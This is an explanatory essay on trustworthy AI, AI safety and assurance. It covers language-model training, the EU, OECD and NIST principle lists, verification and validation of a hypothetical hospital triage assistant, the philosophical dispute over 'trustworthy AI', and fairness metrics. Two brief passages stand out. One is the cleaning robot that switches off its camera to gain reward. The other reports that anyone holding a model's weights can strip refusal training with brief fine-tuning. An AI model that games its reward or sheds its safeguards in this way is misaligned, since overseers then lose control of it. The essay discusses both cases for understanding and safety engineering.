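# Trustworthy AI by Design: Can Safety and Assurance Be Built In?

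## What trustworthy AI, AI safety and assurance mean

Trustworthy AI is a policy and research programme, shaped by government expert groups, that aims to give AI systems properties such as safety, fairness, transparency and accountability. AI safety is a field, shaped by technical researchers, that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals that nobody intended. People in both camps now promise to make testing, validation and transparency part of a system's design rather than add them once it works. Whether safeguards can be built in, or are always added later, depends a good deal on how developers make AI systems.

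### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a training program feeds the model text from a vast collection, much of it from the web, and compares each prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of −ln 0.2, about 1.61, and a probability of 0.8 gives about 0.22. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns rules of grammar and medicine without anyone writing them in, because they help with prediction, and it learns false and dangerous material in the same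 way.

It is hard to build a reliable safeguard into pretraining. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from a conference in Singapore, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have found toxic and even illegal content in common pretraining datasets, and that the scale of the data and its many languages make filtering difficult. Cleaner data also does not reliably make a model safer. In the work they review, harmful text in pretraining sometimes made the resulting system less safe and sometimes made it safer.

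A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions. Post-training, the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers. They also collect judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the weights to favour the preferred kind, and they reward the model for success on tasks with a checkable result, such as programming problems. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, though the knowledge behind a refused answer mostly stays in the weights. Song and colleagues report that an attacker who has the weights can often undo even training meant to resist tampering with a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data.

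The model is then deployed as one component of a product. In an imaginary triage assistant for a hospital's emergency department, a nurse enters a patient's complaint, age and vital signs, and a language model uses these and the medical record to suggest one of five levels of urgency. The arrangement also includes fixed instructions for the model, a connection to the records, a small program that rejects any output other than one of the five levels, a screen, a log, and the nurse, who confirms or overrules the suggestion. The language model is usually called the AI model, and the whole arrangement the AI system. Much of the disagreement over what counts as "built in" arises because some people mean built into the model and others mean built into the system.

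### Trustworthy AI: lists of properties

The phrase "trustworthy AI" owes its career largely to Brussels. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI and gave it two documents to write, a set of ethics guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations, as Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, recounts. A first draft in December 2018 drew more than 500 comments. The final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), appeared on 8 April. Trustworthy AI, on this account, is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

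- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and somebody is in a position to step in;
- technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable, reproducible and resilient, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong;
- privacy and data governance, which takes in the quality of the data and who may have access to it;
- transparency: developers can trace how the system works, explanations suit the person who hears them, and people know that they are dealing with an AI;
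- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being, future generations included;
- accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can get redress.

The group also wrote a list of questions for checking each requirement, tested it with volunteers in the second half of 2019, and published the final version in July 2020 as a checklist for developers to assess their own systems. The guidelines later influenced the EU's AI Act. They also drew criticism from philosophers who doubt that a machine can be trustworthy at all.

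Other bodies wrote similar lists. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles in May 2019: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Forty-seven governments and other parties now adhere to them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The system should be valid and reliable, roughly meaning that it does its intended job and keeps doing it. It should be safe, and it should be secure and resilient enough to withstand attacks and mishaps. Its makers should be accountable for it and open about it, and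 people should be able to understand how it works and what its output means. It should also protect privacy and be fair, which includes limiting harmful bias.

The lists overlap heavily and differ mostly in emphasis. The Europeans, unlike NIST, give human oversight and the environment their own headings. Only NIST arranges the items in a structure. "Valid and reliable" is the foundation for the others, because a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in any other respect, and accountability and transparency relate to all the rest. NIST also acknowledges that the properties can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and a more interpretable model may predict less well. Analysis can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not which property should take priority.

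An engineer can learn from the three lists what people will want from the finished system, but rather little about how to build it. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field, describes an emerging consensus on principles across Europe, the OECD and Britain, but a persistent struggle to turn them into daily practice, above all in regulated sectors such as healthcare. The lists are also less settled than they look. According to a notice now at the top of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and a revised version is in progress. The terminology is changing too. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reports a September order that US agencies write "superintelligence"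 instead of "AI".

### AI safety: why systems do what nobody meant

AI safety began from a different worry. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who build a machine they cannot interfere with in time had better be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they want. Few researchers worked on this problem for decades. Small institutes took it up from about 2000, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide readership in 2014. In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark sorted the research needed into verification, validity, security and control. A year later Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described "concrete problems" using the example of an imaginary cleaning robot, which might switch off its camera if it were rewarded for seeing no mess.

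These researchers were interested in failures like this one, where the robot follows its instructions literally but not as intended. A fairness audit would not find the problem, and a transparency rule would reveal it only if somebody happened to look in the right place. However, the early safety literature said little about redress or discrimination, which were central to the Europeans.

The programmes have since grown closer. Governments took up the word "safety" in 2023, when Britain announced an AI Safety Institute. *Evolving with innovation* explains that the OECD's 2024 revision of its principles puts strong emphasis on safety and risk management. The Singapore document is probably the clearest example of the two programmes coming together. More than a hundred people from 11 countries attended the conference behind it in April 2025, and the contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic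 and Google DeepMind, of government institutes, and of Chinese and American universities. Russell and Tegmark sat on the planning committee. In the opening lines, Song and colleagues explain "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", which merges the two vocabularies.

They divide research into assessing risk, developing systems, and controlling systems after release. For development, they borrow the usual steps of safety engineering: specify what the system should do, validate that this is what people need, design and build the system to match the specification, and verify that it does. They deliberately leave out policy, and describe technical work as necessary but not sufficient. They also admit that "alignment" in practice means making an AI behave as intended. The field uses the term for making an AI's goals match those of its makers, but scientists still largely do not know what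 goals, if any, today's models have.

Safety and security are easily confused, and Chinese uses one word for both. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), borrows a distinction from the assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, that safety is about the system harming its surroundings and security is about the surroundings harming the system. The difference has practical consequences, as when the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its work. But a failure in either can undermine the other. In Zhao's example, the makers of a self-driving car claim to have a measure against every hazard they identified, and their safety claim fails because of a security flaw that lets an attacker slip in a software update changing how the car perceives the road.

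### The engineering idea behind "by design"

Safety engineers have long ranked protective measures. Under ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery, designers first remove hazards, then fit guards where removal is impossible, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. Workplace-safety agencies teach a longer list based on the same logic: eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, adding engineering controls, changing how people work, and handing out protective equipment. The order reflects what each measure needs to keep working. A warning works only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it every time. A guard works until it breaks or a worker in a hurry takes it off, whereas a hazard that has been removed needs no upkeep. After an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England killed 28 people in 1974, the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed up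 the lesson as "What you don't have, can't leak," meaning that plants should hold less of the dangerous substance to begin with.

Two later movements applied this idea to computing. Ann Cavoukian, for many years the privacy commissioner of Ontario, developed "privacy by design" in the 1990s. Its core principle is close to Kletz's, since a service that never collects dates of birth cannot lose them. The EU's data protection regulation has made data protection by design a legal duty since 2018. "Secure by design" is the counterpart for software. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad urged manufacturers to remove whole classes of weakness, such as default passwords, before shipping and to stop leaving that work to customers.

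The lower steps of the ranking carry over easily to AI. An on-screen notice that the assistant can make mistakes is a warning, and an output filter is a guard. Elimination is harder, because in a general-purpose model the hazard and the usefulness often come from the same knowledge. A model that knew no microbiology would be safer in one respect but couldn't help a hospital laboratory. Song and colleagues point to laboratory protocols that serve both harmless and harmful biology, and to harmful tasks that a user can split into innocent-looking pieces.

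A developer can choose a less general system. Song and colleagues argue that the hardest systems to control combine autonomy, generality and high competence, and that leaving out any one of them lowers the risk. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at that one task and easy to control. A hospital could likewise do its triage with a small statistical model trained only on triage records. That model would never write a convincing phishing email, but it would also understand little of a nurse's free-text notes. The hospital gives up a useful ability to remove a hazard, which is roughly the trade-off that Kletz offered the chemical industry.

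### Verification, validation and assurance

All of these approaches need a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For the triage assistant, one clause might require it to suggest one of the two most urgent levels whenever the blood-oxygen reading is below 90 percent.

Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. Testers could run the assistant on 10,000 past cases with low readings and count the ones where it suggests a lower level. Because the clause is simple, an engineer could instead add a few lines of ordinary code that run after the model and raise the level whenever the reading is low, then prove that the code always does this.

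Validation means checking that the specification captures what people need. Suppose the assistant always follows the clause. It could still leave a patient who is dangerously short of oxygen in the waiting room, because pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen through a fingertip, tend to read too high on dark skin and may show 92 for such a patient. Further verification would not reveal this problem, since the assistant is meeting its specification. Somebody has to compare the suggestions with what happened to the patients, and ask whether the number in the rule was a good stand-in for what doctors care about.

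Song and colleagues use two old engineering questions, "did I build the system right?" for verification and "did I build the right system?" for validation. They apply the second to the finished system as well as to the specification. NIST's definition of validation, taken from the international quality standard, ties it to "a specific intended use or application". A children's hospital, for example, can learn very little from a system's good results on adults. The qualification matters more for general-purpose AI than for most products, because a language model has no single intended use until someone puts it into a product.

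Assurance is evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated claim about a stated system and use. Song and colleagues define it more loosely, as the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended. The stricter definition makes it easier to tell when assurance is missing. "Our triage assistant is safe" is too vague to be a useful claim. A better claim would be that version 3 of the assistant, used in this adult emergency department with a nurse confirming every urgency level, rates fewer than 1 in 1,000 truly urgent patients as non-urgent.

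To make that claim with the customary 95 percent confidence, the hospital needs about 3,000 urgent cases without a single miss. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* urgent cases would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5 percent only when *n* reaches about 3,000. A run of 200 cases without a miss would support a bound of only about 1.5 percent. The 3,000 cases support the claim only if they resemble the patients the hospital will see, and if the doctors who decided which patients were "truly urgent" got it right. The hospital has to argue for both conditions, because testing more cases of the same kind can't establish them. Engineers call the written set of claims, evidence and reasoning an assurance case.

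Evidence also goes out of date, because version 4 of the assistant is a different system and next winter's patients will be different people. For security at least, there may be a limit in principle to what checking before release can do. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and it presents the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

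### A test for "built in"

Safety can enter at three places: the model (its data, training and architecture), the system around it, and the process that produces evidence about safety. In our example, the surrounding system includes code that enforces the oxygen rule. The assistant also has no connection to the pharmacy, so it cannot order drugs whatever its output. The process might require fresh test results before any new version reaches the ward. This does not by itself make the assistant safer, but it stops people from using one whose safety they have not checked. Zhao, again following Bloomfield and Rushby, prefers "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" as the goal of assurance, and would place as little trust as possible in the opaque model and as much as possible in simpler parts around it. This position is reasonable, but it becomes harder to defend as the model takes on more tasks.

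A built-in safeguard comes from how the system is made, so removing it means remaking part of the system. An added-on safeguard is attached to a system that already works without it. A practical test is to ask what someone would have to remake to remove the safeguard.

| Safeguard in the triage assistant | What it takes to remove it |
|---|---|
| Notice that the assistant can make mistakes | Deleting a line of text |
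| Filter that blocks advice to send a patient home | Switching off one component; the rest runs as before |
| Refusals learned in post-training | A short spell of further training, for anyone who holds the weights |
| No connection to the pharmacy system | Building the connection and obtaining access rights |
| Dangerous material left out of pretraining | Finding the material and training the model on it |

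The safeguards nearer the bottom are closer to being built in. People argue about refusals, but by the test they are closer to the filter than to the missing data. Although refusals are in the weights, the pretrained model had its abilities before it was trained to refuse and keeps them if the refusals are removed.

The result also depends on what counts as the system. Song and colleagues mention an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. The filter is part of the design if the system is the whole product, but an outside control if the system is only the language model. Anyone who claims that safety is built in therefore needs to say which system they mean. The result also depends on who is trying to remove the safeguard. A customer who can use a model only through the developer's website cannot retrain it, so they can no more remove its refusals than change its architecture.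 If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, whoever has them can retrain the model to remove the refusals.

The test measures how firmly a safeguard is attached, not whether it is good. The oxygen rule, for example, is bad for some patients. The hospital can correct it the same afternoon if it is a few lines of code. But if the developer trained it into the model along with many other behaviors, correcting it requires another round of training, and then another 3,000 test cases to find out what else has changed.

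## The dispute over whether "trustworthy AI" is a meaningful term

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, helped write the European guidelines as the European University Association's representative on the expert group. Barely a day after they were published, he criticized them in an op-ed for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* (2019). He called the idea of a trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also found the guidelines "deliberately vague", though he thought them the best in the world on the subject.

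The complaint that "trustworthy" cannot meaningfully describe machines is independent of the complaint that the word is too vague, though people often conflate them. A word can have a precise meaning and still not apply to machines, or it can apply to machines but be so vague that any company can commit to it. Replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" would answer the first complaint but not the second, since companies could use "reliable" just as easily in their marketing.

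### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Philosophers of trust usually begin by distinguishing it from reliance. People rely on seat belts and heating systems when they act on the assumption that these will work, but trust seems to involve something more. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces the distinction to a few sources, above all Annette Baier, who observed in 1986 that people can be betrayed when they trust but only disappointed when they merely rely. A driver whose seat belt fails may have a complaint against the manufacturer, but the belt has not betrayed the driver as a friend could. In 1996, Karen Jones concluded that trust is not an attitude people can take toward machinery.

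There is less agreement about what the extra ingredient is. For Baier it is goodwill. Other philosophers look for a moral obligation or a commitment, and Jones later proposed that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to come through. The triage assistant would fail all of these tests, since it works in the same way whether or not a nurse is counting on it. The full argument runs like this:

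1. Trusting someone is more than relying on them.
2. The extra element is that the trusted party has goodwill, or is under a moral obligation.
3. AI systems have no goodwill and no obligations.
4. So AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and people can only rely on them.
5. Anyone who calls a system trustworthy anyway directs trust at the wrong party, and is likely to hold the wrong party responsible when something goes wrong.

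Step 4 is stronger than the claim that AI is untrustworthy. It implies that a language model, unlike a con man, cannot even be untrustworthy. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) defends this step by testing AI against three families of theories of trust. AI fails the theories that require goodwill and those that require moral responsibility. It passes the theories that treat trust as just a calculation about what the other party will do, but Ryan thinks those theories describe reliance rather than trust.

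Freiman's main worry is step 5, that if people come to see the system itself as owing them something, the individuals and institutions that design, audit and maintain it will escape proper moral and legal scrutiny. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whose work Freiman surveys, compares software with cars. When a car causes an accident, the law can hold its manufacturer responsible, and she sees no reason to treat a software company differently just because its product is complicated. The comparison is persuasive about who ought to be responsible, but it is less clear that calling a system "trustworthy" shifts responsibility away from them. Freiman offers no case in which a company escaped blame because of the label, so step 5 is a prediction about how people will use the word.

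Metzinger's reason for caring was different. He pointed out that an untrustworthy government or corporation with good, robust AI will behave unethically more effectively. A year later he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the expert group, repeated the point in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, using Hungary, Poland, Facebook and Google as examples. But they also called the European Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable", which suggests that by then they thought the word was misapplied rather than worthless.

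Some defenders of trust in AI reply that people already trust things that are not persons. Matthias Braun, Hannah Bleher and Patrik Hummel give the examples of a prosthesis, a guide dog and an institution. Al's *(E)-Trust and Its Function* answers that animals and institutions can respond to being trusted, while today's narrow AI systems cannot. This answer covers the guide dog and the institution but not the prosthesis. Its wearer may well say they trust it, and a defender of the five steps has to treat that as a loose use of the word.

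### Redefining the term or redirecting it

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, accept step 3, at least for present systems, and agree with step 1 that reliability is not enough. They reject step 2 and its assumption that trust in a machine must follow the pattern of trust in a person. They begin by asking what the notion of trustworthy AI is for. In the European guidelines, accuracy and resistance to attack come under just one of the seven requirements, and most of the others concern values such as fairness and human autonomy. They therefore define a trustworthy AI system as a reliable one that also has value-laden features, such as fairness and transparency, which play the role that goodwill plays in a person.

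Their main example is a system that detects skin cancer from photographs. Such systems have matched or beaten doctors in tests, but some do significantly worse on dark skin, and nobody can reconstruct how they reach a diagnosis. Zanotti and colleagues conclude that reliability leaves out something important. The worse results on dark skin are weak support for this conclusion. A system that misses melanomas on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and a tester who reported results separately for each group would find that out without any richer notion of trust. The opacity is better support, because a patient might still be owed an explanation even if the system were right every time.

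Zanotti and colleagues also try to show that trust in people and trust in AI share enough to deserve the same word. Someone climbing an old, rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it is vulnerable and cannot be sure that Jessie will pay attention. But Jessie's moral obligation not to let go on purpose offers some guarantee beyond a good record of holding ladders. They argue that the values and ethical constraints in an AI system similarly offer some guarantee beyond its test results. They think this is why nobody needs a theory of trust in thermostats, which do not make opaque decisions about people's health or liberty with little human guidance.

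The comparison breaks down, though. The obligation gives Jessie a reason to hold on in situations nobody has rehearsed, and it gives the climber a grievance against Jessie if Jessie lets go. A fairness constraint gives the system no such reason. Somebody has to test whether the system satisfies the constraint, and if it doesn't, the grievance is against the developer or the hospital, which is what worried Freiman. Zanotti and colleagues consider stretching "reliable" to cover ethics instead. They reject this partly because engineers might then treat moral questions as design constraints and feel that they had dealt with them. But a definition of "trustworthy" that lists features of the system seems open to the same mistake.

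In a follow-up paper, *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, three of the same philosophers (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) offer a second reply to the objection. They argue that it assumes both that trust in AI must copy trust between people and that the word "trust" is literal, so rejecting either assumption is enough to answer it. If "trust" is not literal, "trustworthy AI" is a metaphor, and the phrase can be meaningful even if step 4 is literally true.

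Romaric Jannel and Jonathan Tallant do not dispute the premises. Their *Trustability and Trustworthiness* (2026) distinguishes being fit for trust at all, which they call trustability, from deserving it. One of them said in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's newsletter that they use the distinction to work out when AI systems are "genuine candidates for human trust". A stranger on a train is trustable, whether or not they are trustworthy, but a hammer is not trustable, so the question of whether it deserves trust does not arise. Tallant likewise says in a related paper, *Untrustworthiness*, that some things are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

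Jannel and Tallant treat present AI systems as tools, much closer to the hammer, so they can accept steps 1 to 4. But they reject Metzinger's further inference that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is therefore nonsense. In their view, it can refer to trustworthy governance and use of AI, where the people and institutions in charge are the ones being trusted. Step 5 then becomes advice to look for trustworthiness in those people and institutions.

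This seems the better reply, mainly because people would have to change little in how they use the word "trust". They would still have to say what a trustworthy institution would do, and Freiman's survey is useful here. Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong ask for four things. The system has to be reliable. Someone has to monitor its limits and its makers' promises about it. The system has to take account of the interests of those who depend on it, starting with the most vulnerable. Someone also has to disclose how it works and who profits from it. Of these, only reliability is mainly a matter for engineers.

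### A term that anyone can sign up to

None of this answers the complaint that the term is vague. Freiman notes that the United States, China and the European Union have all built policy on the phrase "trustworthy AI", and the three governments probably don't mean the same thing by it. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, describes trust as a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that different groups can work on together while understanding it differently. On that account, the term lacks an agreed definition because worldviews clash, and more technical work will not produce one.

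Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) make a sharper, more political argument in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*. They apply critical discourse analysis, a close reading of a text for the power relations behind its wording, to the European guidelines and the group's policy recommendations. Their theory comes from the political philosophers Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe. For Laclau, an "empty signifier" is a word that can unite a coalition because nobody has fixed its meaning. For example, investors in energy-saving technology and activists who want people to consume far less can both support "sustainability", as long as nobody asks what it requires. Usually one member leads the coalition and gets its own interpretation accepted as common sense.

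Stamboliev and Christiaens match the guidelines' terms "lawful, ethical and robust" to lawyers, ethicists and industry respectively, and argue that industry leads. In their reading, ethics mostly comes in late, to deal with the effects of innovation already under way, and trustworthiness serves partly as a selling point for European companies. The guidelines discuss conflicts between ethical principles, such as autonomy and the prevention of harm, but hardly any between ethics and profit, and they barely mention the option of not building a system. The companion recommendations foresee retraining for half of all employees within four years, with little thought that the employees might object. The checklist is written for managers, and a typical question, "Did you assess the type and scope of data in your data sets?", makes little sense to a patient or a warehouse worker.

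They write that the term's "vagueness is not a disadvantage but a necessity," since a tighter definition would have driven somebody out of the coalition. The arrangement even gives ethicists some bargaining power, because industry wants their approval. They do object to who leads the coalition. They see three possible futures for ethicists: they could carry on as junior partners, be absorbed into corporate strategy, or break with the consensus and fight for their own meaning of the term. They recommend the third.

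The observation about the checklist is the most solid, because anyone can read the questions and see whom they address. The claim that ethics comes second is shakier. It rests partly on the group recommending, rather than requiring, that values be built into the design. But the whole document is voluntary, including what it says about robustness, and as Smuha pointed out, the Commission never gave the group the power to write binding rules. A close reading can show whose interests the wording suits, but finding out how the wording was chosen requires asking the people who took part in the drafting.

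### What happened to the red lines

According to Chris Klöver and Alexander Fanta in *No red lines*, the group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define what nobody in Europe should do with AI. After holding several workshops, the two produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

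Industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines", and neither it nor the word "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. The guidelines instead use the words "concerns" and "tensions" for issues that developers should weigh and document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, told the reporters that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term was deleted. Bonefeld-Dahl ran Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft, and she declined to comment. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 26 of the 52 experts came from companies or their associations, and four were ethics specialists.

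The account of who deleted the material comes from people on the losing side, and nobody from industry gave the reporters another version. There is some outside support for the claim that material disappeared. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a blog post written the day after the guidelines were published, Haggstrom (2019) mentions working with Metzinger on text that did not reach the final version and shares Metzinger's disappointment.

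Academics also pressed for a cut, so the dispute was not simply between ethics and industry. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, both prominent in AI ethics, threatened to resign if the document kept a section on long-term risks, such as systems that slip out of human control or become conscious. The section was removed, and only a footnote remains, recording that some members took such risks seriously and many thought them unrealistic. In addition, one of the two people drafting the red lines worked for Zalando. Stamboliev and Christiaens admit that the boundary between their two camps is fuzzy, but the drafting history suggests that it was too fuzzy for their analysis to handle easily.

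The ideas on the list also lasted longer than the phrase. The guidelines recommend that AI systems not present themselves as human. The EU's AI Act later banned certain kinds of social scoring and limited police use of live facial recognition, although it exempts military systems. It is hard to agree to a prohibition and carry on as before, because a prohibition names an act that someone either commits or doesn't. That may be why the prohibitions were put in a law rather than in a document that needed 52 people to agree.

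### Restating the claims as claims about reliability

Ryan wants the field to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Freiman expects that it won't, because too many people already use the term and correcting them would waste effort better spent elsewhere. A developer can still make the substitution privately to test what a claim amounts to. Zanotti and colleagues adopt the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, on which relying on something always means relying on it *to do* something. A person can be called trustworthy without reference to any task, but a developer who calls a triage assistant reliable has to name the task it can be relied on to do, which is the beginning of a specification.

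Several of the European requirements can be restated as claims of this kind with little loss. Robustness can be restated in full, and the oxygen rule is already such a claim. Privacy can become the claim that no patient record leaves the hospital's servers. Part of transparency can become the claim that the log keeps every suggestion with the data behind it. Whether an explanation on the screen matches what the model computed is also a question about reliability, but it is much harder to answer.

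Fairness can be tested, but this takes more cases. Suppose the hospital wants to claim that the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 urgent patients in each of four groups with different skin tones. The overall claim required roughly 3,000 urgent cases without a miss. The hospital now needs that many from each group, or about 12,000 in total. If it wants 95 percent confidence in all four claims at once, a standard correction raises the total to about 17,500. No amount of testing can establish whether those are the right groups, or whether an equal rate of missed emergencies matters more than an equal rate of false alarms.

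A claim of human oversight is about both the software and the nurse. The software must let the nurse overrule any suggestion, and the nurse must notice the bad ones, even when tired at four in the morning. The hospital can also measure how many the nurse catches by slipping wrong suggestions into simulated cases, but the remedy for a poor result may be another nurse rather than a change to the software.

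The assistant cannot itself be accountable. It can keep a log, but it cannot owe a patient an apology or compensation, so a vendor who advertises "accountable AI" has to say who will answer for it. Most claims about benefit to society also fail to describe the assistant itself, because the benefit depends on how it is used. An insurer could use the same assistant, with the same accuracy, to identify expensive patients and turn them away, and a more reliable assistant would make this more effective. *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI* (Stamboliev, 2026) makes the related argument that accuracy, robustness, safety and lawfulness are all necessary but not sufficient to protect citizens' interests.

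The restatement also leaves out part of what people get from trusting one another. A good colleague will usually act sensibly in a situation nobody foresaw, such as the arrival of a patient with symptoms from a chemical spill, but a reliability claim covers only the conditions in which someone has grounds for it. Developers of language models try to train general good behaviour into them, hoping it will carry over to cases nobody listed. Whether that has worked is itself a question about reliability, and is especially hard to answer because testers can't list those cases in advance either.

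## Turning principles into requirements that can be tested

A tester can only check a system against something specific. To test whether an AI system is fair, people have to turn the principle of fairness into a property of the system, the property into a metric that a program can calculate, and the metric into a threshold. Then they need a test that compares the system's score with the threshold. Different people usually make these choices, and some of the principle's meaning is lost at each step.

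### From principle to test

For the triage assistant, the principle of fairness came from an expert group and later from legislators, who left its meaning open.

The developer's product team then has to say what fairness means for this system. It might settle on the property that the assistant works as well for older patients as for younger ones. That is reasonable, but much narrower than the principle. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) connect fairness with justice, mutual respect and what people owe each other, and they object that most work on AI fairness considers only the people about whom a system makes predictions. In a hospital, this leaves out the clinicians. A nurse who has to answer for both overruling the assistant and not overruling it may have a complaint about fairness that no statistics on patients would show.

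Next, somebody has to choose a metric. "Works as well" could mean any of these:

- the assistant rates the same share of each group as urgent, which statisticians call statistical parity;
- it raises false alarms about the same share of the non-urgent patients in each group;
- it catches the same share of the urgent patients in each group;
- an "urgent" rating is equally likely to be right in each group.

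Kaas and colleagues find no widely agreed way of choosing a metric, and compare the process to a "Choose Your Own Adventure exercise" for developers. The choice may well fall to whoever writes the evaluation code. A metric also measures an outcome but not how it came about. In one of their examples, a hiring model discriminates against women, and the developer adds a rule that the system must select one woman for every man. The numbers are now equal, but the model is as biased as before, and the rule does not ensure that it picks the right women.

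Two groups almost never get the same rates, so somebody also has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Regulators occasionally do this. Since 1978, US employment regulators have treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. More often, an engineer or a manager chooses the number. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed eighteen senior practitioners, including an architect of driver-assistance software who aims for one failure per 100 million hours. They also point out that research on trustworthy AI treats each property as a target to satisfy and rarely covers organisations that can only partly achieve several at once.

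A threshold turns a value judgement into a number that looks technical. In triage, the judgement is roughly how many needless nights in hospital are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. Someone who sees only the number can't tell whether it was based on ethics, the budget, or the previous version's performance.

Testers design the last step, and their problems are mostly practical. By the same reasoning that called for 3,000 urgent cases earlier, the architect would need about 300 million hours of driving without a failure to support the target with 95 percent confidence. Ten thousand cars driving day and night would take more than three years to do that, so the argument has to rest mainly on how the software is built. The fairness test is more manageable. Suppose the hospital allows false alarm rates to differ by up to 2 percentage points between groups, and the rates are around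 5 percent. The hospital needs roughly 900 non-urgent patients in each group to rule out a larger gap if the test finds no difference, and about four times as many if it finds a difference of 1 point.

Testers also need to know who belongs to which group. Every patient record has a date of birth, but many lack ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts its use. Makers of high-risk AI systems could already process such sensitive data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to other AI systems and models. They may do so only when other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

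### Why a classifier cannot be fair in every sense

Suppose the hospital tests the assistant on 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients. Half of the older patients and a fifth of the younger ones are truly urgent (the groups' base rates). In both groups, the assistant catches 80 percent of the urgent patients (its detection rate), and 80 percent of the patients it rates as urgent really are urgent (its precision). On these two measures, it seems to treat the groups identically.

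| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 500 | 200 |
| Urgent and rated urgent | 400 | 160 |
| Not urgent but rated urgent (false alarms) | 100 | 40 |
| Not urgent in total | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

An older patient who isn't urgent is four times as likely as a younger one to get an urgent rating anyway, and perhaps to spend the night attached to a monitor for no reason. The general formula, which the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, is:

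false-positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

The base rate times the detection rate gives the correct alarms as a share of all patients. At 80 percent precision there is one false alarm for every four correct ones, a ratio of (1 − precision) / precision = 0.25. Multiplying the correct alarms by this ratio and dividing by the share of patients who are not urgent gives the false alarm rate. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the older patients and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the younger ones, where the first factor is the ratio of urgent to non-urgent patients.

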